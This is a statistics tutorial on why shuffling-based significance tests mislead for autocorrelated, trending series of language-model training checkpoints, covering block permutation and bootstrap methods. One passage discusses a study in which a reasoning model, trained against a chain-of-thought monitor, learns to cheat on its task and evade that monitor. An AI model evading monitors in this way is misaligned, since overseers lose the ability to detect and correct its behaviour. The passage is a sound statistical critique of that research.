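# Permutation and surrogate-data tests for autocorrelated training-checkpoint series

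## Checkpoint series and the logic of a permutation test

A permutation test is a way to judge whether two sets of measurements are related. The analyst repeatedly shuffles one set while keeping the other in order, and counts how often the shuffled data show a relation at least as strong as the one in the real data. If that happens rarely, chance is a poor explanation of the real relation. A surrogate-data test uses the same reasoning but compares the real data with artificial series that keep some chosen properties of the original and are otherwise random.

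Both methods matter to people who study how neural networks learn. These researchers save copies of a model throughout training, measure two quantities on every copy, and ask whether the quantities move together. But successive measurements from one training run resemble each other, and most measurements drift in some direction as the model learns. Ordinary significance tests, including the simplest permutation test, don't account for this similarity or drift.

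### The Pythia checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) published 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 language models in *Pythia*, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They saved each model before training and then after every 1,000 training steps up to step 143,000, which makes 144 checkpoints. (One step is one update of the parameters, using about 2.1 million tokens, the fragments of text that the model reads.) The other ten checkpoints are from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512. Measuring the accuracy of Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters, on one task at every checkpoint gives a *checkpoint series* of 154 values of one metric, in order, from one training run.

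The spacing is very uneven. Eleven of the 154 checkpoints fall within the first 512 steps, less than 0.4% of training. "One checkpoint earlier" can mean one step earlier or 1,000 steps earlier, and a method that counts in checkpoints treats these gaps as equal. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) drops the ten early checkpoints to get even intervals, while *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) picks 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B spaced roughly evenly in the logarithm of the step. The first approach loses the start of training, when some metrics change fastest, and the second leaves only 19 points, which is few for any test.

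Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) found in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* that the Pythia-1B checkpoint labelled step 116,000 holds weights from a different run. The weights at steps 115,000 and 117,000 are nearly identical, but those labelled 116,000 differ from both. Excluding this checkpoint leaves 153 usable values.

A typical claim about such series is that a metric of the model's internals tracks a metric of its capabilities. *TopoGeoScore* (2026) plots geometric metrics of a network against its accuracy on test data from a different year, with one point per saved epoch, and finds Spearman (rank) correlations of about 0.97 to 0.98. It concludes that the metrics "track training progress and model quality within a run."

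Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, make a similar but more cautious claim. They divided Pythia-1B into 144 components and measured each component's Fisher trace and ablation effect at every checkpoint on a bracket-matching task. The Fisher trace measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to small changes in the component's parameters. The ablation effect measures how much the predictions change when the component's output is set to zero. Over the 148 checkpoints not used to choose settings, the median Spearman correlation between the two series was 0.59. For changes from one checkpoint to the next, adjusted for the model's loss, weight scale and training step, it was 0.51, and they attribute much of this to a trend that the whole model shares.

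A correlation of 0.59 across 148 independent observations would have a p-value below one in a trillion. Ji and colleagues rightly do not calculate the p-value this way, because 148 checkpoints from one run are far from independent.

### The test, step by step

Call the two series $x$ and $y$. A permutation test goes as follows.

1. Choose a statistic that is large when the series are related, such as their correlation, and compute it on the real data.
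2. Rearrange $y$, leave $x$ alone, and compute the statistic again.
3. Repeat this $m$ times, and let $b$ be the number of rearrangements whose statistic is at least as large as the real one.
4. Report $p = (1+b)/(1+m)$.

The $m$ rearranged values stand in for the null distribution, the values that the statistic would take if the null hypothesis were true.

Suppose there are four checkpoints, where $x$ is 1, 2, 3, 4 and $y$ is 10, 20, 30, 40. The correlation is 1. There are 24 orders for $y$, and none of the other 23 gives a correlation of 1, so $p = 1/24$, or about 0.042. Fisher originally proposed going through every order like this in 1935. For 154 checkpoints, the number of orders has 272 digits, so analysts draw a random sample instead. If 12 of 999 random rearrangements give a correlation at least as high as the real one, $p = 13/1000 = 0.013$.

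The added ones in $(b+1)/(m+1)$ keep the test's false-positive rate from exceeding the chosen threshold. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain them by treating the real arrangement as one more member of the set. If the null hypothesis is true, the real statistic is equally likely to occupy any of the $m+1$ places in the ranking, so the chance that $b$ or fewer of the others match or beat it is exactly $(b+1)/(m+1)$, leaving ties aside. The formula is slightly conservative when the same rearrangement can come up twice. Many programs report $b/m$ instead. With 20 rearrangements and a threshold of 0.05, that version rejects when $b$ is 0 or 1, which happens in 2 cases out of 21 under the null hypothesis, so the false-positive rate is 9.5% instead of the intended 5%.

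The formula also sets a minimum p-value of $1/(m+1)$, which matters when a study runs many tests. If a study tests all 144 components of Pythia-1B and uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by 144, it needs at least 2,879 rearrangements before any component can pass. Using $b/m$ instead can produce false positives, because some p-values come out as exactly zero and pass any correction. Phipson and Smyth calculate that testing 30,000 genes with no real effects, using 1,000 permutations each, would give about 30 p-values of zero.

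### What a rearrangement must leave unchanged

A permutation test assumes that, under the null hypothesis, nothing distinguishes the real arrangement from the others. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, give a sufficient condition. Let $X$ be the data and $G$ the set of permitted rearrangements. The test is valid if $G$ is a group and $X$ and $gX$ have the same joint probability distribution for every $g$ in $G$. Being a group means that $G$ includes leaving the data unchanged, the reverse of each rearrangement, and the result of applying any two rearrangements in succession.

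The proof starts from the real data and lists every arrangement that $G$ can produce. Under the null hypothesis, each was equally likely to be the one that occurred. At most 5% of them can rank in the top 5% of the list, so the real one ranks there with probability at most 5%. The group condition guarantees that the list is the same whichever arrangement one starts from. Without it, the test can produce too many false positives or too few. Hemerik and Goeman give the example of "balanced" permutations, used in practice, in which each new group takes equal numbers from each old one. These permutations look fairer than ordinary shuffles but produce too many false positives.

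For two series $x$ and $y$, rearranging $y$ leaves their joint distribution unchanged if the series are independent and the rearrangement preserves the distribution of $y$. A small p-value is evidence against these two assumptions together. It may mean that the series are related, or only that the rearrangement changed the distribution of $y$. In the four-checkpoint example, any two steadily rising metrics would give $p = 0.042$ even if they were unrelated, so free shuffling produces far too many false positives in checkpoint series.

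Romano and Tirlea (2020), in *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series*, study the related problem of testing whether a series has zero correlation with itself one step earlier. They show that shuffling the series gives an exact test if the null hypothesis is that the values are independent draws from one distribution, but that the false-positive rate can come arbitrarily close to 100% if the null hypothesis is only that this correlation is zero.

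Three properties of a series decide which rearrangements it allows.

*Autocorrelation* is the correlation of a series with itself at an earlier time. At a lag of $k$ steps, Romano and Tirlea estimate it as

$$\hat\rho(k) = \frac{\frac{1}{n-k}\sum_{i=1}^{n-k}(x_i-\bar x)(x_{i+k}-\bar x)}{\hat\sigma^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of values, $\bar x$ their mean and $\hat\sigma^2$ their variance. For the series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 the value at lag 1 is 0.6. The same six numbers in the order 4, 1, 6, 2, 5, 3 give −0.98. A shuffle keeps every value, and with it the mean and the variance, but it does not keep the autocorrelation.

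A series is *exchangeable* if its joint probability distribution is the same in every order. Five cards dealt from a well-shuffled pack are exchangeable because every order of the same five cards is equally probable. They are not independent, since an ace in first place makes an ace in second place less likely. Free shuffling requires the series to be exchangeable. A training metric that rises gradually is not, because the rising order is far more probable than a scrambled one.

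A series is *stationary* if its joint probability distribution does not depend on when the series starts. This is a weaker condition than exchangeability. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, simulated series that jump to a random state with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise stay where they are. If such a series also begins in a random state, it is stationary, because the states from step 50 onward have the same joint distribution as those from step 1 onward. It is not exchangeable, because long stretches in one state are common and rapid alternation is rare.

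*Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, a later paper by the same author, describes stationarity as a property of all the histories that an experiment could have produced, so it cannot be judged by whether a single history looks steady. If an experiment switches at random between two conditions but always starts with the first, the series of conditions is not stationary, even though it does not drift. Reaction times are not stationary either if people reliably respond faster at the start of a session than at the end. Training loss is similar to the reaction times, since it starts high and falls in every successful run.

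### Independence between two histories

"Independent" still needs a definition, and for time series the obvious one is wrong. It is tempting to treat the 154 checkpoints as 154 draws of a pair of numbers and to ask whether the numbers in a pair are related. Harris starts instead from the experiment as a whole. Imagine repeating it without end. Each repeat yields one complete history $\mathbf{x}$ of the first quantity and one complete history $\mathbf{y}$ of the second. The two are independent if

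$$P(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) = P(\mathbf{x})\,P(\mathbf{y}),$$

that is, if learning the whole history of one quantity in a repeat would not change what one expects of the other in that repeat. Each series may be as autocorrelated as it likes. The definition only rules out a link between them, at any pair of times.

Harris wrote about recordings of neurons and behaviour, where a repeat is another session. For a checkpoint series, a repeat is another training run, and the analyst has to specify what varies between runs. Biderman and colleagues trained all the Pythia models on public data in the same order. Suppose that an unusual batch of text at step 60,000 raises two metrics of Pythia-1B at once. If the imagined repeats change only the random initial weights and keep the order of the data, the bump appears at step 60,000 every time and is not evidence that the histories depend on each other.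 If the repeats also reorder the data, the bump moves from run to run in both metrics together, and the histories are dependent, even though the 154 measured values are the same in both cases.

Correlation over time within one run is a different thing from dependence between histories, and either can occur without the other. Suppose that some runs settle at high values of both metrics and others at low values of both, while within each run the two fluctuate separately around their levels. The correlation over time is then about zero in every run, but the histories are dependent, since a high level of one metric predicts a high level of the other. In the opposite case both metrics follow exactly the same rising course in every run. Their correlation over time is close to 1 each time. Yet the histories are independent by Harris's formula, because someone who knows the usual course learns nothing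 more about one metric from seeing the other. (Harris also describes correlation in words, as a relationship that holds consistently across repeats. This case fits the words and fails the formula, and the formula is what the tests rely on.)

*Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026), a study of fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model), does not treat the checkpoints of one run as independent observations. It computes a correlation within each run and counts the runs in which it is positive. By its calculation, 90 positive runs out of 90 would put the true proportion above 0.96. Such a count is good evidence that the sign repeats across runs, but two metrics that simply rise in every run would produce the same count. It therefore matters that the study also reports correlations after subtracting a time trend.

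Under this definition, the published Pythia-1B run is a sample of size one, because it contains one history of each metric no matter how many checkpoints it has. To get a p-value from it, an analyst must assume something about the structure of the series, and that assumption determines which rearrangements are valid. The available methods differ in what they rearrange: blocks of consecutive checkpoints, the time offset between the two series, the phases of the waves into which Fourier analysis splits a series, the residuals left after subtracting a trend, or, if several runs are available, whole training runs.

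## Why shuffling checkpoints overstates significance

Free shuffling overstates significance in checkpoint series for two reasons, autocorrelation and trend. They usually occur together but need separate treatment, because correcting for autocorrelation does not correct for a trend.

### Autocorrelation without a trend

Take two stationary series $x$ and $y$ that are independent of each other, and suppose that each has a known mean of 0 and a known variance of 1. Their correlation is then roughly the average of the products:

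$$r \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i y_i .$$

Its expected value is zero, so its variance is the expected value of its square:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} E[x_i x_j]\,E[y_i y_j] = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\rho_x(i-j)\,\rho_y(i-j).$$

The expectation splits into two factors because the series are independent, and each factor is an autocorrelation. A lag of $k$ occurs in $n-|k|$ pairs of checkpoints, which is close to $n$ when $k$ is small, so

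$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty}\rho_x(k)\,\rho_y(k).$$

If either series has no autocorrelation, only the term at $k=0$ is nonzero and the variance is $1/n$, the usual value for independent observations. Correlating a smooth series with pure noise therefore doesn't inflate the variance. When both series have positive autocorrelation, the sum is greater than 1. Dividing $n$ by the sum gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give $r$ the same variance.

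Shuffling $y$ destroys its autocorrelation, so the correlations computed after shuffling have a variance of $1/(n-1)$ however smooth the two series were. The observed correlation comes from a wider distribution, so the test overstates its significance.

In an AR(1) series, each value is a fixed fraction $\phi$ of the previous value plus fresh noise, and the autocorrelation at lag $k$ is $\phi^{|k|}$. For two such series with the same $\phi$, the products of their autocorrelations sum to $(1+\phi^2)/(1-\phi^2)$ over all lags. With $\phi = 0.95$ and 154 evenly spaced checkpoints, this sum is $1.9025/0.0975$, or about 19.5, so the effective sample size is $154/19.5$, or about 8. If the series are unrelated, their correlation $r$ has a true standard deviation of about 0.36, while the shuffled correlations have a standard deviation of 0.08. At a nominal 5% level, the shuffle test rejects when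 $|r|$ exceeds 0.16, which is less than half the true standard deviation, so it rejects for about 66% of unrelated pairs.

The same calculation for other values of $\phi$, again with 154 checkpoints, shows how quickly the problem grows:

| AR(1) coefficient of both series | Effective sample size | True standard deviation of $r$ | False-positive rate at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 154 | 0.08 | 5% |
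| 0.5 | 92 | 0.10 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 34 | 0.17 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 16 | 0.25 | 52% |
| 0.95 | 8 | 0.36 | 66% |

These figures rest on a large-sample approximation. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (Ernst and Huang, 2023) implies the same limit for two AR(1) series with normally distributed noise and gives exact values for short series. With $\phi=0.1$, the limit of $n$ times the variance of the correlation is 1.02, but the exact value for ten observations is 1.12. The approximation is rougher still when the effective sample size is only 8, because it treats the means and variances as known when they must be estimated from the same short series. A fuller calculation for normally distributed noise gives a standard deviation of about 0.30 in the 0.95 example and a false-positive rate of about 60%, which is slightly lower than 66% but still too high for the test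 to be useful.

A longer run doesn't help, because the true spread of $r$ and the spread of the shuffled correlations shrink at the same rate. The false-positive rate settles at about 66%.

Saving checkpoints more often makes the test worse. Doubling the number of checkpoints in the same run from 154 to 308 puts each one closer to its neighbour, which raises the coefficient from 0.95 to its square root, about 0.975. The effective sample size stays at about 8, since the run contains no more independent ups and downs. But the distribution of shuffled correlations narrows, because shuffling treats all 308 checkpoints as independent. By the same approximation, the false-positive rate rises to about 75%.

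### Rescaling the statistic

One can correct the width of the null distribution and still shuffle, as Romano and Tirlea do in their test of autocorrelation within a single series. They show that the shuffled autocorrelation, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, approaches a normal distribution with variance 1 for a wide class of stationary series. The sample autocorrelation of the original series, scaled the same way, also approaches a normal distribution when the true value is zero, but its variance, $\gamma_1^2$, need not be 1. This mismatch does not disappear as the series gets longer.

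One of their examples shows how this can happen without any correlation between neighbours. Let $Z_1, Z_2, \dots$ be independent draws from a standard normal distribution and let $X_i = Z_i Z_{i+1}$. Neighbouring values of $X$ are uncorrelated because the sign of one does not help predict the sign of the next. They are still dependent because they share the factor $Z_{i+1}$, which tends to make both large in magnitude when it is large itself. This raises $\gamma_1^2$ from 1 to 3. In simulations with 1,000 values, the ordinary permutation test at a nominal 5% level rejected 17.5% of the time when the dependence reached one step and 33.6% of the time when it reached three. A test may also report a positive autocorrelation when the true one is slightly negative.

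They fix this by *studentising* the statistic, which means dividing it by an estimate of its standard deviation. The estimate must allow for dependence and be recomputed for every shuffle. Both the real and the shuffled statistic then approach a normal distribution with variance 1, so the test has the right false-positive rate in long series. The test is still exact if the values are independent. In the two simulations above, studentising lowered the rejection rates to 5.3% and 5.7%.

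The same idea suggests dividing the correlation of two checkpoint series by an estimate of its standard deviation from the variance formula. This is reasonable for long series with weak autocorrelation, but it would work poorly in the example with a coefficient of 0.95. Romano and Tirlea's theory requires the number of lags in the estimate to grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$, and $\sqrt{154}$ is about 12. Even if the autocorrelations were known exactly, a sum that stops at 12 lags would come to about 14 instead of 19.5. In practice the analyst would also have to estimate them from the equivalent of eight observations. The theory also requires a stationary series whose dependence dies out over time, which excludes any series with a trend.

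### The two-ramp example

Suppose two metrics both rise in a straight line over 154 checkpoints, with $x_t = t$ and $y_t = t$ in every training run. They are then independent in Harris's sense, but their correlation is 1.

A shuffle can match this only by putting all 154 values back in their original order, which will never happen in practice. The test therefore rejects every time, with the smallest p-value the formula allows, which is 0.001 for 999 shuffles and 0.0001 for 9,999.

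None of the corrections so far changes this. Spearman's rank correlation is also 1. Cutting the sample size from 154 to 8 makes no difference, because a correlation of 1 is still significant with eight observations. The variance formula doesn't apply, since it assumes that each series varies around a constant mean.

The rejection is correct in that the values of a ramp are not exchangeable, but it is not evidence that the two metrics are related.

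Real metrics are noisier than ramps, but even a weak trend makes the shuffling test reject too often. If a straight line accounts for a quarter of the variance of each metric and the rest is independent noise, the expected correlation is about 0.25. The threshold under shuffling is 0.16, so the test rejects roughly nine times in ten. An analyst could first subtract the line from each series, but this assumes that the trend is linear and not part of the finding.

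### Random walks

A series can also appear to trend when nothing is pushing it in any direction. In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus fresh noise, so it is an AR(1) series with a coefficient of 1. Nothing pulls it back towards a mean, so it wanders up or down for long stretches. Two independent random walks often move together, or in opposite directions, for most of their length.

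The statistician Udny Yule described the problem in 1926 and called the results "nonsense-correlations". One of his examples was a correlation of about 0.95 between the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England and the death rate, both of which fell over several decades. He also found correlations between artificial random walks that were far larger than the theory for independent observations predicts. Clive Granger and Paul Newbold brought the problem to economists' attention in 1974. They regressed one simulated random walk on another, and the standard test gave a significant result about three quarters of the time.

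More data does not solve this problem, as Peter Phillips explained in 1986. As two independent random walks get longer, the correlation between them approaches a fixed distribution instead of converging to zero. *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths* (2021) notes that this distribution covers the whole range from −1 to 1. Philip Ernst, Larry Shepp and Abraham Wyner derived its variance analytically in 2017. The variance is 0.2405, which gives a standard deviation of 0.49. The correlation between two unrelated series of independent observations would vary this much only if each series had about five observations.

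Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, applied a free-shuffling permutation test to simulated pairs of independent random walks. They used the distance correlation, which can detect both linear and nonlinear relations. With 100 values per walk, the test rejected independence in 94% of 300 pairs at a nominal 5% level. With 500 or 2,000 values, it rejected in all 300 pairs. The same test rejected between 4.7% and 5.0% of the time when applied to the individual steps of the walks, which are independent draws.

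They also prove that the rejection rate tends to 100%. Let $T$ be the squared distance covariance of the real data (the numerator of the squared distance correlation), and let $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ be the average distances between pairs of values within each series. Over all possible shuffles, the average of the statistic is exactly $\bar a\bar b/(n-1)$. A nonnegative quantity can reach $T$ in at most a fraction of cases equal to its average divided by $T$, so

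$$p \le \frac{\bar a\,\bar b}{(n-1)\,T}.$$

For two random walks, $\bar a\bar b/T$ does not grow with $n$, so the p-value shrinks towards zero roughly as $1/n$, and longer series make a nonexistent relation look more significant.

Many checkpoint studies use rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the values. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, show that this barely helps. For independent random walks, the limiting standard deviation is 0.47 for Spearman's correlation and 0.49 for the ordinary correlation. It is only 0.33 for Kendall's rank correlation, but Kendall's correlations are generally smaller, and so is their threshold for significance. With 2,000 values, the standard tests reject independence when Spearman's correlation is more than 0.044 from zero or Kendall's is more than 0.029 from zero, and both tests reject it about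 94% of the time for these independent walks. Xie and Zhu prove that free shuffling fails in the same way.

If an analyst assumes that the series are random walks, a correct test needs a far higher threshold, which Xie and Zhu put at about 0.81 for Spearman's correlation. Ji and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.59 between the Fisher trace and the ablation effect in Pythia-1B. This would look highly significant if the checkpoints were independent, but it falls well short of the random-walk threshold. The two metrics may still be related, since nobody has shown that they behave like random walks, but whether the correlation is significant depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about the series.

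A test with the correct threshold can still miss real dependence. Xie and Zhu construct two walks in which the steps of the second are a function of the squared steps of the first, so the first walk completely determines the second. The test detects this dependence only about 5% of the time, no more often than it would reject by chance.

### Mouse neurons and cryptocurrency prices

These failures are just as large in real data. In *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, Meijer (2021) used public recordings of 40,010 neurons from 58 mice to correlate each neuron's firing rate, minute by minute, with the prices of Bitcoin and Ethereum at the time of the recording. At the 5% level, 70.5% of the neurons correlated significantly with Bitcoin and 68.8% with Ethereum. When Meijer replaced the prices with random numbers, 4.9% of the neurons correlated significantly. The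 variance formula predicts this drop because the firing rates were as autocorrelated as before, but the random numbers were not autocorrelated.

After a Bonferroni correction for the number of tests, 34.7% of the neurons still had a significant correlation with Bitcoin and 33.9% with Ethereum, so testing many neurons was not the main problem. The correction assumes that each p-value is correct. By the approximation above, if each of the 144 components of Pythia-1B gave two unrelated AR(1) series with a coefficient of 0.95, about 60 components (42%) would falsely pass a Bonferroni-corrected test.

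Even with free shuffling, 41.5% of the neurons remained significant. Meijer does not explain why this is lower than 70%, but the test may have counted correlations in only one direction, which would roughly halve the figure. Two methods that keep the price series in order brought the rate close to 5%. Comparing each neuron with prices from other dates gave 5.6%, and the linear shift gave 4.2%.

Meijer then filtered the prices to find which fluctuations were responsible. Removing the slow ones, which take more than about three hours per cycle, greatly reduced the number of significant neurons. Removing the medium or fast ones increased it somewhat.

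The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* gives an example of how a slow change misleads a test. Suppose an electrode moves and loses a neuron after the first 100 trials of an experiment. If the images in those trials happened to appear mostly on the left, the neuron seems to respond to images on the left. An ordinary test counts this one coincidence as 100 observations. The same problem arises in a checkpoint series if two metrics each change level once during training, at about the same time.

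### Smoothing before correlating

Researchers often smooth training curves to make them easier to read. If they then correlate the smoothed curves, the data include autocorrelation added by the smoothing.

Exponential smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of the new value and the previous smoothed one:

$$s_t = \alpha x_t + (1-\alpha)s_{t-1}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, four fifths of each smoothed value comes from the previous one. If $x$ is pure noise, $s$ is an AR(1) series with a coefficient of 0.8. Free shuffling works correctly for two unrelated noise series of 154 values, but after smoothing, their effective sample size is 34 and the false-positive rate is about 36%. If the series already had a coefficient of 0.95, smoothing both reduces the effective sample size from about 8 to between 5 and 6 and raises the false-positive rate from 66% to about 71%. Meijer's result with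 the filtered prices is consistent with this, since removing fast fluctuations is a form of smoothing.

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) correlated curves smoothed in this way. They studied monitors, which are language models that read another model's written reasoning and judge whether it is cheating on its task. During training they tracked the monitor's accuracy and an estimate of the mutual information between the monitored model's reasoning and its answer, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about the answer. They smoothed both series with $\alpha = 0.2$, averaged each over three training runs, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the averages. They also calculated ordinary correlations within a moving window of 50 evaluation points and took the mean.

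When training rewarded the model for satisfying the monitor, Anwar and colleagues reported that the two metrics were "strongly correlated throughout training." Spearman's correlation was 0.93 on a set of programming problems and 0.87 on a set of mathematics problems. The mean correlations within the moving window were lower, at 0.84 and 0.48. When they added a reward for mutual information, Spearman's correlation fell to 0.35 and 0.04, which they interpret as breaking the link between monitoring the model and the model hiding what it is doing.

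They report no p-values for these correlations, so they make no false claim of significance, but the correlations are still hard to interpret. Smoothing alone could not plausibly produce a correlation of 0.93, because the programming series has about 135 points, and correlations between two smoothed noise series of that length would have a standard deviation of about 0.18. A shared trend could produce it, and they report that both metrics fell as the model learned to evade the monitor. Averaging over three runs strengthens this effect because it cancels much of the noise in each run and keeps the trend they share.

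The moving window removes some of the long trend, but it leaves few observations. Fifty points of smoothed noise carry about as much information as 11 independent ones, so the correlation in a single window has a standard deviation of about 0.30 even if the metrics are unrelated. The comparison between the two kinds of training is better evidence than any one correlation, since all the curves had the same smoothing. But the added reward also kept the monitor's accuracy high. This reduced the decline common to both metrics, which could lower their correlation even if the connection between them had not changed.

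If the raw values are exchangeable, an analyst can test smoothed curves validly by shuffling the raw values and then smoothing each rearrangement, because the smoothing becomes part of the statistic and affects the real and shuffled data alike. Shuffling values that have already been smoothed does not give a valid test. For most checkpoint series, neither order gives a valid test, because the raw values have autocorrelation and a trend and so are not exchangeable.

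## Rearranging and resampling blocks of checkpoints

Free shuffling fails partly because it separates neighbouring checkpoints. Block methods instead cut a series into stretches of consecutive checkpoints and rearrange or resample the stretches. This preserves the autocorrelation within each stretch, and only the joins between stretches are artificial.

Blocks are useful because dependence usually fades with distance. Politis and White (2004), in *Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap*, state a standard version of this condition, called strong mixing. It requires the largest possible gap between $P(A \cap B)$ and $P(A)P(B)$ to shrink to zero as $k$ grows, where $A$ is any event that depends only on the series up to some moment and $B$ is any event that depends only on the series from $k$ steps later onwards. Blocks much longer than the memory of the series are then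 nearly independent of each other, because most of the values in one are far from any value in the next.

An ordinary bootstrap estimates how much a statistic varies between samples by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the observed values. Kunsch (1989), in *The Jackknife and the Bootstrap for General Stationary Observations*, drew whole blocks of consecutive values instead. Another approach is to fit a model to the series and resample its errors, which should be close to independent. Kunsch deliberately avoided fitting a model, so the analyst can use the method without knowing the form of the dependence, as long as they know roughly how long it lasts. The theory requires the series to be stationary, and the blocks to get longer as the series does while becoming a smaller fraction of it.

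This requirement is hard to meet with checkpoint series. In an AR(1) series with a coefficient of 0.95, values 16 checkpoints apart still have a correlation of 0.44, and the correlation doesn't drop below 0.05 until they are 59 checkpoints apart. A run of 154 checkpoints has only two full blocks of that length. In a random walk or a series with a trend, the dependence never fades, so no block is long enough.

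### Block permutation

*Independence Testing for Multivariate Time Series* (Mehta, Chung and colleagues, 2019) uses blocks in a permutation test. For two series $x$ and $y$, the test works as follows, with small changes explained below.

1. Choose a block length $\ell$ and cut $y$ into $K$ consecutive blocks of that length, dropping any checkpoints left over from both series.
2. Put the blocks of $y$ in a random order, without changing the order inside any block. Leave $x$ alone.
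3. Compute the statistic on $x$ and the rearranged $y$.
4. Repeat this $m$ times and calculate the p-value from the ranking of the real statistic, as in any permutation test.

The null hypothesis is that the two series are independent and the blocks of $y$ are exchangeable. If both hold, the test is exact, because the reorderings of $K$ equal blocks form a group. When checkpoints are left over, Mehta and colleagues instead fill the last block with values from the start of the series. With 154 checkpoints and blocks of 16, the tenth block would contain the last ten values followed by the first six. Some values can then appear twice, and the reorderings no longer form a group. Their p-value also omits the 1 added to the numerator and denominator, so it can be zero.

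The blocks of an autocorrelated series are not quite exchangeable, because the end of one block resembles the start of the next and reordering the blocks breaks this resemblance. Mehta and colleagues therefore prove only that the false-positive rate approaches the nominal level as the series get longer. They assume that the two series are jointly stationary, that dependence fades with distance in time, and that the block length grows more slowly than the series. In their simulations of AR(1) series with a coefficient of 0.5, the test was valid with as few as 70 values.

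A coefficient of 0.95 is much harder. Two checkpoints that are $k$ apart fall in the same block only in a fraction $1-k/\ell$ of cases, and otherwise the reordering usually separates them. Ignoring the few pairs that end up together again by chance, the variance of the correlation after block shuffling is about

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{|k|<\ell}\left(1-\frac{|k|}{\ell}\right)\rho_x(k)\,\rho_y(k).$$

The formula for the true variance is the same but without the factor in brackets, so the shuffled correlations always vary too little when the autocorrelation is positive. The table gives the results of this approximation for the 148 Pythia-1B checkpoints that Ji and colleagues analysed, treated as evenly spaced.

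| Block length | Whole blocks | Smallest possible p-value | False-positive rate, coefficient 0.5 | False-positive rate, coefficient 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (free shuffling) | 148 | practically zero | 13% | 66% |
| 8 | 18 | practically zero | 6% | 27% |
| 16 | 9 | 0.000003 | 5% | 16% |

In the milder case, shuffling blocks of 8 checkpoints brings the false-positive rate down nearly to the intended level. In the harder case, even blocks of 16 still produce about three times as many false positives as they should.

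Longer blocks would help, but the series contains few of them. The 148 checkpoints contain only four whole blocks of 32. Four blocks have $4! = 24$ orders, including the real one, so the p-value cannot fall below $1/24$, or about 0.042. Drawing 999 random reorderings doesn't lower this limit, because about 42 of them will reproduce the real order. With three blocks, the minimum is 0.17, so no result can be significant at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction for the 144 components of Pythia-1B needs at least 2,880 orders. That requires at least seven blocks, which limits the block length to 21.

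Some block-based tests have a different null hypothesis. *Measuring the Arrow of Time* (Bhandari, 2026), for example, reverses blocks of a record to test whether a set of series looks statistically the same when played backwards. This test is exact if its null hypothesis holds for the chosen blocks. But both closely linked and unrelated series can look the same in either direction, so the result is not evidence about independence.

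### Block bootstraps

A block permutation uses every block exactly once. A block bootstrap draws blocks with replacement, so some parts of the run appear several times in a resample and others not at all. The three common versions of the block bootstrap differ in how they choose the blocks.

In the *moving-block bootstrap*, which Kunsch proposed, a block may start at any checkpoint that leaves room for $\ell$ values, so the blocks overlap. With 144 checkpoints and blocks of 16, there are 129 possible blocks. The analyst draws nine of them and lays them end to end. The first and last checkpoints each belong to only one possible block, while a checkpoint in the middle belongs to 16, so the ends of the run are underrepresented.

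The *circular-block bootstrap* removes this imbalance by joining the end of the series to its beginning. Every checkpoint can then start a block, and each belongs to 16 blocks. The join is harmless in a long stationary series, but in a training metric it can put the value from step 143,000 right before the value from step 0.

The *stationary bootstrap* also joins the ends of the series but uses random block lengths. After each value, it continues to the next checkpoint with probability $1-1/\ell$ and otherwise jumps to a random place in the series, so the block lengths follow a geometric distribution with mean $\ell$. Politis and Romano (1994), in *The stationary bootstrap*, introduced random lengths to make the resamples stationary. Resamples made from fixed-length blocks are not stationary, because joins can occur only at fixed positions.

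The extra randomness makes the stationary bootstrap less precise. Politis and White originally calculated that, for estimating the variance of a mean, the circular version's smallest achievable mean squared error was between 33% and 48% of the stationary version's. That calculation relied on another author's earlier mistake. Patton, Politis and White (2009), in *Correction to “Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap”*, put the figure at 76%, a much smaller disadvantage. *Limit Theory under Network Dependence and Nonstationarity* (2023) still calls the stationary bootstrap "unattractive" because of its larger errors. But Politis and White note that it is less sensitive to a badly chosen block length, which probably matters more for 150 checkpoints because nobody knows the right length.

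### Confidence intervals and tests of independence

A block bootstrap can answer two different questions about a pair of series, depending on whether both series use the same blocks.

For a confidence interval, the analyst draws one set of blocks and applies it to both series. If a block covers steps 40,000 to 55,000 in $x$, it covers the same steps in $y$, so values from the same checkpoint stay paired. The resampled correlations scatter around the observed one, and the middle 95% of them form an approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation.

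A test of independence needs resamples generated with no association between $x$ and $y$, so the analyst draws blocks from each series separately. This keeps most of the short-range autocorrelation within each series but breaks the link between them. The resampled correlations then scatter around zero and approximate the null distribution. Block permutation breaks the link in a similar way but leaves one series unchanged.

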